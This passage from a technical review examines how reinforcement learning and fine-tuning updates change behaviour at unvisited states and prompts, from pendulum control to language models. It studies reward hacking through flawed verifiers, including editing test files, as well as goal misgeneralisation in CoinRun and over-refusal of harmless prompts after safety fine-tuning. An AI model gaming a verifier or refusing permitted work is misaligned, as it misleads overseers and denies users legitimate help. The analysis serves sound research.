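The identity and circular systems are extreme cases, so Razin and colleagues also analyse systems in which every entry of $A$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{D}$. Without control, the first $D$ states of a trajectory in such a system almost surely span the whole space. Theorem 1 states that one update with learning rate $\eta$ already reduces the expected optimality measure relative to the baseline's:

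$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[E_{\text{opt}}(K^{(2)})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[E_{\text{opt}}(K_{\text{baseline}})\big]} \le 1 - \eta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{D}$$

Here $K^{(2)}$ is the controller after the first update. The guaranteed reduction is tiny because the theorem holds only for learning rates up to $1/\big(4DH(H-1)(4H-1)!!\big)$, where $(4H-1)!!$ is the product of all odd numbers up to $4H-1$. For $D = H = 5$, that product is about 650 million, and the guaranteed reduction is at most 15 parts in a trillion.

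A second version of the theorem holds with high probability instead of on average, but only for large systems. Even with one training start and a horizon of 2, a probability of 95% requires a state containing at least 25,201 numbers. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only the first update, only the optimality measure and only normally distributed matrices.

Their experiments suggest that the true effect is much larger. With $D = H = 5$ and 100,000 updates, controllers in the identity system did not extrapolate, as the theory requires. Those in the circular and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly. Controllers in random systems often extrapolated less than those in the circular one, which the theory does not explain. Raising the horizon to 8 improved extrapolation, but training with much longer horizons was too unstable to produce controllers consistently.

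### Pendulums and quadcopters

The theory does not automatically carry over to neural networks. *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe, 2026) proves that when the state is a single number, training the weights of a small network changes the controller differently from directly training its gains, the factors by which it multiplies the state. The network's weights act as a preconditioner on the gains. The kernel between two orthogonal states is also generally nonzero in a network, so training can affect directions that would stay unchanged in a linear controller.

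Razin and colleagues tested networks with four layers of width 50 on two simulated tasks. In one, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright, to an angle of 3.14 radians, and keep it there. It trained from only two starting positions, half a radian to either side of upright (2.64 and 3.64). When tested from five new positions, including hanging straight down, the pendulum finished between 3.10 and 3.18.

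The same network could also have learned a policy that fails at the new starts. When an extra training term rewarded such failure, the network still brought the pendulum upright from the two training starts but left it hanging down from all five new ones. Ordinary policy gradient therefore succeeded at the new starts because of its implicit bias, not because of the training objective alone.

Early in training the controller does almost nothing, so the pendulum falls from its training starts through the lower angles. Razin and colleagues see this as the counterpart of exploration in the linear theory. I calculate that an uncontrolled pendulum released at 2.64 radians passes the horizontal at roughly 4 radians per second, whereas the test starts were at rest. Training therefore covered similar angles but not the same states.

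The quadcopter results are more mixed. The controller had to bring a small drone to a height of 1 metre within one simulated second. Razin and colleagues trained it from seven starts at heights of 0.75 to 1.25 metres and tested it from starts at 0.50 metres. They published results for two controllers trained from the same seven starts, and the two presumably differ only in random seed. Both finished at 1.00 metres from every training start.

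| New start, 0.50 m high | Final height, one controller | Final height, other controller |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 m along the x-axis | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 m along the y-axis | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| −0.25 m along the x-axis | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| −0.25 m along the y-axis | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Razin and colleagues call the extrapolation in the first column of results near-perfect, but that description fits their averaged cost measure better than the individual flights. The drone that ended at 0.50 metres was still falling at more than 3 metres per second. The same controller reached 1.02 metres when the drone started from the mirror image of that start. The two controllers also failed at different starts, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the training starts and final training results alone.

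In a third quadcopter experiment, the drone trained from starts up to 0.5 metres to the side and then flew from starts up to 1.25 metres away. All five flights ended within 0.1 metres of the right height. The uncontrolled drone falls straight down, so exploration, if it means only passing through a state, cannot explain this success. But four of the five flights ended with the drone tilted by more than half a radian, so they went less well than their final heights suggest.

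### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example of bad extrapolation comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

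This is called goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. It differs from ordinary failure, where the agent gets stuck or dies. The training levels were varied enough to teach the agent to jump over obstacles anywhere, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not learn whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end.

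Instead of learning to go right, the agent might have learned to head for the end wall, where the coin always lay in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, trained on the same levels, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore extrapolated differently from the same experience, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

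Sometimes the training data do not favour any particular behaviour at an unvisited state. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which the training did not specify.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

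This remedy is less reliable than these two results suggest. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it at random within a region in the upper right corner. Agents kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. The remedy also requires the designer to know which coincidence to break, which is easy with one coin and one wall but much harder if nobody has noticed it.

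Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin itself mattered little to a standard agent in *CoinRun*. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, while a simple policy that kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the agent avoiding obstacles better. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, derived two candidate reward functions from images of the new levels, and a person chose between them. The resulting agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels.

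The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralisation. It also trained for 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen reward function. The method therefore needs no new reward data, but the experiment does not show that an agent can learn to pursue the coin without training on such levels.

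*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return. An agent has high regret on a level where it runs past the coin, so this approach could direct training towards levels that separate "go right" from "get the coin", but only if the training system can generate them.

### Planning policies that work on larger problems

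Generalisation to unvisited states can also work very well. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) trained policies on small planning problems and tested them on much larger ones. In one task, stacking blocks into a given tower, the policies were trained with at most 7 blocks and tested with 8 to 17, so every test state was unvisited.

A state in these problems is a list of facts, such as which block lies on which, and the facts that should be true at the end. A graph neural network processes the list by passing information between objects that appear in the same fact. It uses the same weights for every object, so it can handle any number of blocks. Since the available actions change with the number of objects, the policy assigns logits to the possible next states instead of actions.

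Ståhlberg and colleagues used two versions of an actor-critic method. One updates the policy using a single sampled next state, and the other uses all possible next states. The table shows how many test problems the policies solved when they always took the most probable step to a state they had not yet passed through in that attempt.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Solved, sampled next state | Solved, all next states |
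|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Carry balls between rooms | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 80% | 100% |
| Run a lift | 2–8 floors, 1–5 passengers | up to 59 floors, 29 passengers | 97% | 100% |
| Visit cells in a grid | up to 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Collect rewards in a grid | 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 40% | 80% |
| Collect spanners, tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 82% | 68% |
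| Deliver packages by truck and plane | small problems | larger problems | 77% | 36% |

Across all ten tasks, the policies solved 87% and 88% of the 220 test problems. In six of the tasks, they solved all or nearly all the problems. But the samples are small. The tower task had 23 test problems, and a policy that fails on 12% of such problems would still solve all 23 about one time in twenty.

The conditions were also much more favourable than in CoinRun. The network received the relevant facts instead of pixels, and the system had a model of which states could follow each state. Training sampled uniformly from all the reachable states in the small problems, so it was less likely to leave out whole kinds of situation. When Ståhlberg and colleagues let the agent follow longer trajectories during training, as is usual in reinforcement learning, performance got worse.

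Most of the failures had identifiable causes. In the package task, the network's architecture cannot express whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city. Adding this fact to the state raised the share of solved problems to 91%. In the reward-collecting task, the nearest reward was sometimes too far away for the network's 30 rounds of message passing. More training on the same small problems would not have removed either limit.

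Another cause was the training objective. Finding the shortest plan is intractable in some of these tasks, even though simple rules can find a longer plan that works. A policy that learns to be optimal on small problems may therefore learn something that does not extend to large ones. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) had already reported this for methods that learn optimal values. In the package task, Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective from finding short plans to reaching the goal without going in circles. With both this change and the extra fact in the state, the policy solved every test problem. The tower task is a puzzling exception, because optimal planning is intractable there too, yet the policies solved every problem without changing the objective.

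The network could express what the spanner task required, but its policies failed when problems contained more nuts or spanners than in training. Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the neural critic with a table of exact values, which included the values of dead ends (states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal). The policy, still a neural network, then solved all the test problems. They suspect that the original training had sampled too few dead ends for the critic to value them correctly.

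## Reinforcement learning on language models: effects on other prompts

In the response-level view of a language model, each prompt is a state and each complete response is an action. The kernel formula splits the change in a response's probability into a part from training on its own prompt and a part from training on all other prompts.

### Own-prompt and cross-prompt terms

Suppose training uses $N$ prompts with equal weight and follows the exact expected policy gradient in very small steps. The reward for response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ is $r(x', y')$. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) write the resulting change in the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

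$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \operatorname{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\Big[r(x', y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so it includes the softmax factors that the logit kernel leaves out. The covariance is taken over the model's own responses to $x'$. It is positive if responses that earn more reward at $x'$ tend to have log-probability gradients that point in the same direction as that of $y$ at $x$. Li and colleagues take the decomposition from work by Ren and Sutherland and by Tomihari.

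The term with $x' = x$ is the own-prompt term. The other terms make up the cross-prompt effect, which requires shared parameters. A prompt outside the training set has no own-prompt term, so any change in its responses is a cross-prompt effect.

### Responses never sampled at a trained prompt

The own-prompt term alone can have surprising effects on responses that were never sampled. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, of which A, B and C are correct and D is wrong. The table shows the probabilities after one update with a learning rate of 1, assuming each response's logit is a separate parameter and the sampled response gets an advantage of +1 or −1.

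| Response | Before | After a reward for A | After a penalty for D | After a penalty for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0.203 | 0.359 |
| C | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.180 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Rewarding A lowers the probability of every other response, including the correct responses B and C. Penalizing D lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.092, with almost all of the increase coming from B and C. A penalty raises the logits of the other responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable response gains the most and can take probability from the rest.

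Penalising a language model for one response can shift probability towards the response it already found most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and Ren attributes it to negative gradients, the updates that make a response less likely. The effect is most severe when the penalised response was already improbable. If the model is penalised for its most likely response instead, the probabilities become more even.

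A model that learns from its own samples would produce D only once in a hundred attempts, which limits the damage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so it can push the rejected one down on every pass through the data, however improbable it has become. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect with rejected responses that are already improbable, which it calls "easy negatives". DPO shrinks the gradient once the model separates the two responses well, but often not enough to prevent the effect.

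DPO can even make the preferred response less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, a term from a 2024 paper led by Noam Razin. It can happen when responses share parameters, but not when every response has its own logit, because DPO then raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose two numbers describe each response, and its logit is their weighted sum. The preferred response is (1, 0), the rejected one is (0.8, 0.6) and a third is (0, −1). Their probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. DPO moves the weights in the direction of the preferred response's numbers minus the rejected one's, (0.2, −0.6). With a step of size 1, the three logits change by 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6, and the probabilities become 0.25, 0.11 and 0.63. The preferred response is now more likely relative to the rejected one, which is all that DPO optimizes,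 but both have become less likely, and the third response, which was not in the preference pair, has gained the probability they lost.

Published analyses differ on how general this is. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites two in which the expected DPO gradient often lowers the preferred response's likelihood, and a third that describes the fall as inevitable. The case with separate logits shows that the fall is not inevitable in a single update. Ren also describes a related problem in GRPO, called lazy likelihood displacement, and traces it to tokens in failed responses that training should not have penalised. A method that identifies such tokens improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

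Sampling from the current model doesn't remove the bias towards responses that are already probable. For two equally rewarded responses in a table, Li and colleagues give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V)$$

where $V$ is the prompt's pass rate, the probability that a response earns the reward. The more probable response pulls ahead until the model passes every time. A correct response that was too rare to be sampled therefore tends to become rarer still relative to the common correct ones.

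In theory, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model prevents this. The policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Equally rewarded responses keep their original odds, so A, B and C would end near 0.606, 0.253 and 0.141 with a small $\beta$. This holds for responses nobody has sampled too. But it describes the optimum, and real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty.

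### A wrong answer that several prompts accept

Cross-prompt effects matter especially when the reward is flawed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called the verifier checks each response. If it accepts some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce them, which is a form of reward hacking. At the optimum above, the ratio of wrong to right among accepted answers at each prompt is the same as before training. But because prompts share parameters, training on other prompts can raise or lower this ratio.

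Li and colleagues analyse a wrong answer $h$ that the verifier accepts on some set $U$ of prompts and rejects on the others. In their coherent-kernel model, a push on $h$ at one prompt also moves $h$ at another, by an amount $\kappa_{xx'}$, while correct answers at different prompts do not affect each other. If the pass rate $\bar V$ is the same everywhere, this part of the kernel changes the log-probability of $h$ at the rate

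$$\frac{W_x}{N}\,(u_{\text{eff}} - \bar V), \qquad u_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sum_{x' \in U}\kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}{\sum_{x'}\kappa_{xx'}\,\pi(h \mid x')}$$

where $W_x$ is the sum in the denominator. Every prompt that accepts $h$ pushes it up, and every prompt that rejects it pushes it down, because a reward of 0 is below the prompt's average. The quantity $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of the model's tendency to produce $h$ that falls on accepting prompts, weighted by the kernel. The wrong answer spreads if this share exceeds the pass rate.

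Suppose there are ten prompts, the model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.05 at each, and every $\kappa$ is 1. At a pass rate of 0.5, the rate is −0.015 if two prompts accept the answer and +0.015 if eight do. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, even the answer that eight prompts accept has a rate of −0.005. Training can thus amplify a wrong answer early on and suppress it later. (For the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one, one must also subtract the correct answer's own gain.)

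The formula does not include the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts. Two verifiers with the same rate can therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether the model repeats the accepted mistakes across prompts.

### An experiment with multiplication

Li and colleagues tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among all 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, without changing the false-positive rate.

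The model was first trained on examples in which a small share of the answers were the accepted wrong strings. After this training, its accuracy was 0.441, and its hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged 0.128 over the problems. It was then trained with reinforcement learning for 400 steps, with ten random seeds per condition. The table gives the average change in the hack fraction.

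| Training method | Learning rate | Each wrong string accepted on 1 problem | One wrong string accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with sampled responses | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

Hacking was always worse when all the problems shared the wrong string. Whether it rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate, and the theory for very small steps does not predict this dependence. At a learning rate of 0.001, the average for the shared string is misleading, because the ten final hack fractions ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 and their median was below the starting value.

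To isolate the effect of sharing parameters, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the same transformer and trained it on that problem alone. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many problems accepted the string. When all 64 accepted it, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 0.959. This is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the amplification.

The evidence for suppression through sharing is weaker. The separate copies also reduced hacking, so most of the fall in the left-hand column would probably have happened without sharing. An additional effect appears only in the log-odds of the wrong answer against the correct one, which fell by 1.00 more in the shared model. At the start of training, the cross-prompt term raised the log-probability of a wrong string that only one problem accepted. Any suppression through sharing therefore must have come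 from the correct answer's probability rising faster, or have happened later in training.

In a further experiment, the starting model produced the same wrong string about equally often on all the problems, and only the verifier's decisions varied. The theory predicts more suppression here, because more of the string's probability is on problems where the verifier rejects it. The shared model suppressed the string more than a policy with separate parameters whenever the verifier rejected it on at least some problems. When the verifier accepted it on half of the problems, the hack fraction ended 0.069 lower with the shared model.

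The coherent-kernel model correctly predicted the sign of the cross-prompt effect on the odds in 93% of 28 averages over problems, but in only 70% of individual cases. The part of the kernel it leaves out was typically about as large as the whole effect. The model is useful for identifying which mistakes are dangerous, but it predicts the effect at a particular prompt poorly.

The practical effects can be large. Li and colleagues studied a verifier that accepted two wrong strings for each problem, one common to all problems and one specific to that problem. They compared removing the common string with removing all the problem-specific ones, which eliminates the same number of errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first repair led to an accuracy of 0.987 and the second to 0.909. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so nobody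 monitoring only that reward would have noticed the difference in accuracy.

A KL penalty did not eliminate the hacking. When only one problem accepted the wrong strings, a penalty of 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value, as the theory of the optimum predicts, but training without the penalty would have lowered it. Accuracy also fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

Studies of full-sized language models disagree on whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacks or only preserves those already present. Li and colleagues suggest that the studies that found amplification covered hacks that work on nearly every task, such as editing the file that contains the tests, while the others covered flaws specific to one task. This is plausible, but nobody has measured $u_{\text{eff}}$ in those models. The hacks in the multiplication experiment were identical strings that the researchers had taught the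 model, whereas a full-sized model may word the same trick in many ways.

### Which strategies transfer to other prompts

The multiplication model was tested on the problems it trained on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives how a whole training run affects a simplified model on prompts outside the training set. This simplified model first picks a reasoning strategy $z$ and then an answer. It makes both choices with softmax policies that are linear in frozen features, so the kernel is constant.

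Their main assumption is that the features $\phi(x_i)$ of the training prompts are orthogonal to each other, though the proof extends to linearly independent ones. The model must also be able to fit the correct answers perfectly. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, training then converges at each training prompt to

$$\pi(z \mid x_i) \propto \pi_0(z \mid x_i) \times \begin{cases} e^{R(x_i,z)/\beta} & \text{if } z \text{ is valid for } x_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

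where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $R(x_i, z)$ is the final probability of a correct answer with strategy $z$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to valid strategies, in their original proportions. A valid strategy that was rare at the start stays rare relative to the others. With no penalty at all, only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start survive.

At another prompt $x'$, the change is a weighted product of the changes at the training prompts:

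$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\phi(x') \cdot \phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

The overlap $c_i$ plays the same role as the 0.8 that linked U4 to V in the five-state example. If every overlap is zero, the choice of strategy at $x'$ never changes.

Each strategy has a total, which is the sum of the overlaps of the training prompts where it is valid. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability at $x'$ concentrates on the strategies with the highest total, whether or not they work there.

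For example, suppose a new prompt has overlaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 with three training prompts. Algebra is valid for the first two, exhaustive search for the first and third, and recalling a known result only for the third. Adding the overlaps for each strategy gives 1.0 for algebra, 0.8 for search and 0.3 for recall. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these strategies at the new prompt, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of algebra rises to 0.92 and that of search falls to 0.08. In the limit, algebra has all the probability. This helps if algebra works for the new prompt. If only search works, the model can no longer solve the prompt, even though search earned full reward on two of the three training prompts.

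Cheng and colleagues use the same model to explain why supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate given responses, may cause more forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that works. If algebra and search both solve a training prompt but the demonstration uses algebra, supervised fine-tuning eventually stops the language model from using search on that prompt.

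### How well large models match the theory

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table shows benchmark scores in percent, where RL is reinforcement learning and SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma before | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
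|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing correctly) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

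Reinforcement learning on mathematics changed behaviour on tasks that have little to do with mathematics, and the direction of the change varied. Training on the same problems lowered Qwen's ToolUse score by 8 points and raised Gemma's by 9. This is consistent with the theory, because the two models have different features and different starting preferences. But almost any other pattern would have been consistent with it too, since nobody measured the overlaps or predicted which strategies should survive.

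Some failures also have little to do with choosing a strategy. On one ToolUse prompt, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, but then invented a continuation of the exchange and repeated the call, so it lost the point.

The orthogonality assumption is hard to defend for these models. Even linear independence, a weaker condition, requires at least as many feature dimensions as prompts. For 48,000 problems, that means at least 48,000 dimensions, far more than these models have in their final feature vectors. Tomihari found that the features of distinct prompts overlap heavily in other language models.

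The more direct evidence comes from comparing the strategies Qwen used before and after training. For each of 240 test questions, another language model sorted 16 responses from each version by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the prediction that training concentrates probability on fewer strategies. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. These strategies may not be new, since a strategy that the original model uses 4% of the time would be missing from 16 samples about half the time.

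Larger samples show how much training can change the probability of a rare success at a prompt outside the training set. On one planning problem, the original Gemma model failed in all 1,024 attempts, which implies a success probability below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, while the trained model succeeded in 749. Training can also sharply reduce the probability of success. After training on a mixture of mathematics and programming, Qwen went from 375 correct programs to none on a problem that requires an efficient algorithm, because every program it wrote was too slow.

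The share of problems that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts also rose in some cases and fell in others. After mathematics training, Qwen's share rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task, but fell from 90% to 83% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The fall comes from two questions, one of which the original model had solved three times and the other once, so it could easily be chance.

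### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

In both of Cheng and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores outside mathematics far more than reinforcement learning did. The fine-tuned Qwen scored lower on 10 of 14 non-mathematics benchmarks, and the fine-tuned Gemma on all 14. Part of the drop is probably because the models stopped answering in the expected format. Both scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test where guessing in a readable format would score about half the points. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times higher than the reinforcement learning runs, so the algorithm was not the only difference.

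*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, regardless of the training algorithm, forgetting follows from the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on prompts from the new task. Reinforcement learning forgets less because, among the policies that solve the new task, it tends to find one close to the original. On a small test task with handwritten digits, runs with both methods fell on a single curve of forgetting against divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the fit as $R^2 = 0.96$, so the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

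A distance measured at visited states predicts average damage at states outside the training data, even though the measurement uses no prompts from the old tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, reach a similar conclusion by varying the training data. They taught Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which it could not do at all beforehand. The table gives percentage scores for the 3-billion-parameter version.

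| Training | Steps | Jigsaw puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | Questions about images (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 60.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 66 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 59.5 |
| SFT on answers alone | 200 | 53 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT on reasoning by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70 | 74.2 | 90.3 | 50.0 |
| SFT on responses from the RL model | 2,670 | 70 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 54.0 |

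The three supervised runs used the same settings, so the differences between them come from the data and the number of steps. Supervised training on the reinforcement learning model's responses caused the least forgetting on most tests, though not all. Reinforcement learning itself still caused less forgetting, so the data do not explain everything. Performance on RefCOCO collapsed after training on answers alone, partly because of another change of format. When asked to locate an object, the model often replied with a bare list of numbers, as it would for a puzzle.

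To explain the forgetting, Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the size of the tangent kernel from how much each update changed the log-probabilities of earlier answers. The bound was much larger for training on answers alone, which is consistent with the severe forgetting. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, training on GPT-4o's reasoning generally gave a smaller bound than training on the model's own reasoning, yet caused more forgetting. The kernel's size cannot explain this because it doesn't measure whether the change helps or hurts.

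Zhang and colleagues use a symmetry to infer the direction of the effect. To first order, a gradient step that raises the log-probability of text $u$ changes that of text $v$ by as much as a step on $v$ with the same learning rate would change that of $u$. Because the original model already assigned fairly high probability to its own reasoning, they infer that pretraining on older knowledge had made that reasoning more likely, and that training on the reasoning should therefore do little harm to the older knowledge. The inference is suggestive but loose, since other parts of the pretraining data could have made the reasoning probable. The symmetry also holds only for plain gradient steps, not for sign-based steps like Adam's.

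Even if these explanations are right, reinforcement learning can still make a model worse on other prompts. After reinforcement learning only on mathematics, Qwen got worse at using tools, following instructions and refusing correctly, and it improved less on GPQA-Diamond than it did with supervised fine-tuning. A low KL divergence on the training prompts can indicate that average forgetting will be small, but not which tasks will get worse. It is a single non-negative number per run, so it can't distinguish Qwen's loss on ToolUse from Gemma's gain.

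## Narrow fine-tuning that changes answers to unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning a language model on one topic can change its answers on other topics, though developers often expect those answers to stay roughly the same. In the first-order formula, the change depends on the overlap between gradients, regardless of topic, and this overlap can be large for prompts that a person would consider unrelated. How much of the change the overlap explains varies widely between cases.

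### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to explain how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

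The kernel account predicts this if the kernel between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts is large, because raising the probability of "Sorry" at one then also raises it at the other. Lu and colleagues measured the kernel at the first token of the response, which largely determines whether a model refuses. They used 25 prompts of each kind and divided the norm of each kernel by the norm of a prompt's kernel with itself. The similarity between the two kinds was high from the start and stayed fairly stable, so fine-tuning on refusals did not teach the model to separate them. A norm has no sign, so the evidence that training refusal on one kind raises it on the other comes from the refusal rates, which rose together for both kinds.

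The remedy, DCR, adds a stage before the safety fine-tuning. This stage pushes the model's internal features for 250 harmful-sounding prompts away from those for 500 harmful ones at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. The table compares DCR with two alternatives, one that adds harmful-sounding prompts with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data and one that edits activation directions associated with refusal. The harmful-sounding prompts come from OR-Bench, a set of 1,319.

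| Model | Percentage of prompts | Standard fine-tuning | Helpful answers added | Refusal directions edited | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmful-sounding, answered | 72 | 69 | 54 | 83 |
| | Harmful, safe response | 72 | 77 | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful-sounding, answered | 34 | 53 | 71 | 71 |
| | Harmful, safe response | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Harmful-sounding, answered | 59 | 59 | 53 | 85 |
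| | Harmful, safe response | 93 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

DCR lowered LLaMA's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%. For the two larger models, responses from the DCR version won only 46% of comparisons with the standard version's, as scored by a judge model. Editing refusal directions matched DCR's 71% on Qwen2.5-7B, but its win rate was only 36%.

Changing the suspected cause and seeing the effect shrink is better evidence than a correlation, but this evidence has gaps. Lu and colleagues prove that the contrastive stage lowers an upper bound on the kernel norm, which does not guarantee that the norm itself falls. They measured a large fall, but on prompts from XSTest, which had also supplied the harmful-sounding prompts for DCR. Nobody has shown that the norm also fell on the other benchmarks, where the models became more willing to answer.

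The main alternative explanation is that the model represents refusal as a direction in its activations, and that harmful-sounding prompts also trigger this direction. DCR works by separating activations, so its success is consistent with both explanations. The two hardly conflict, because overlapping features are one part of the kernel.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

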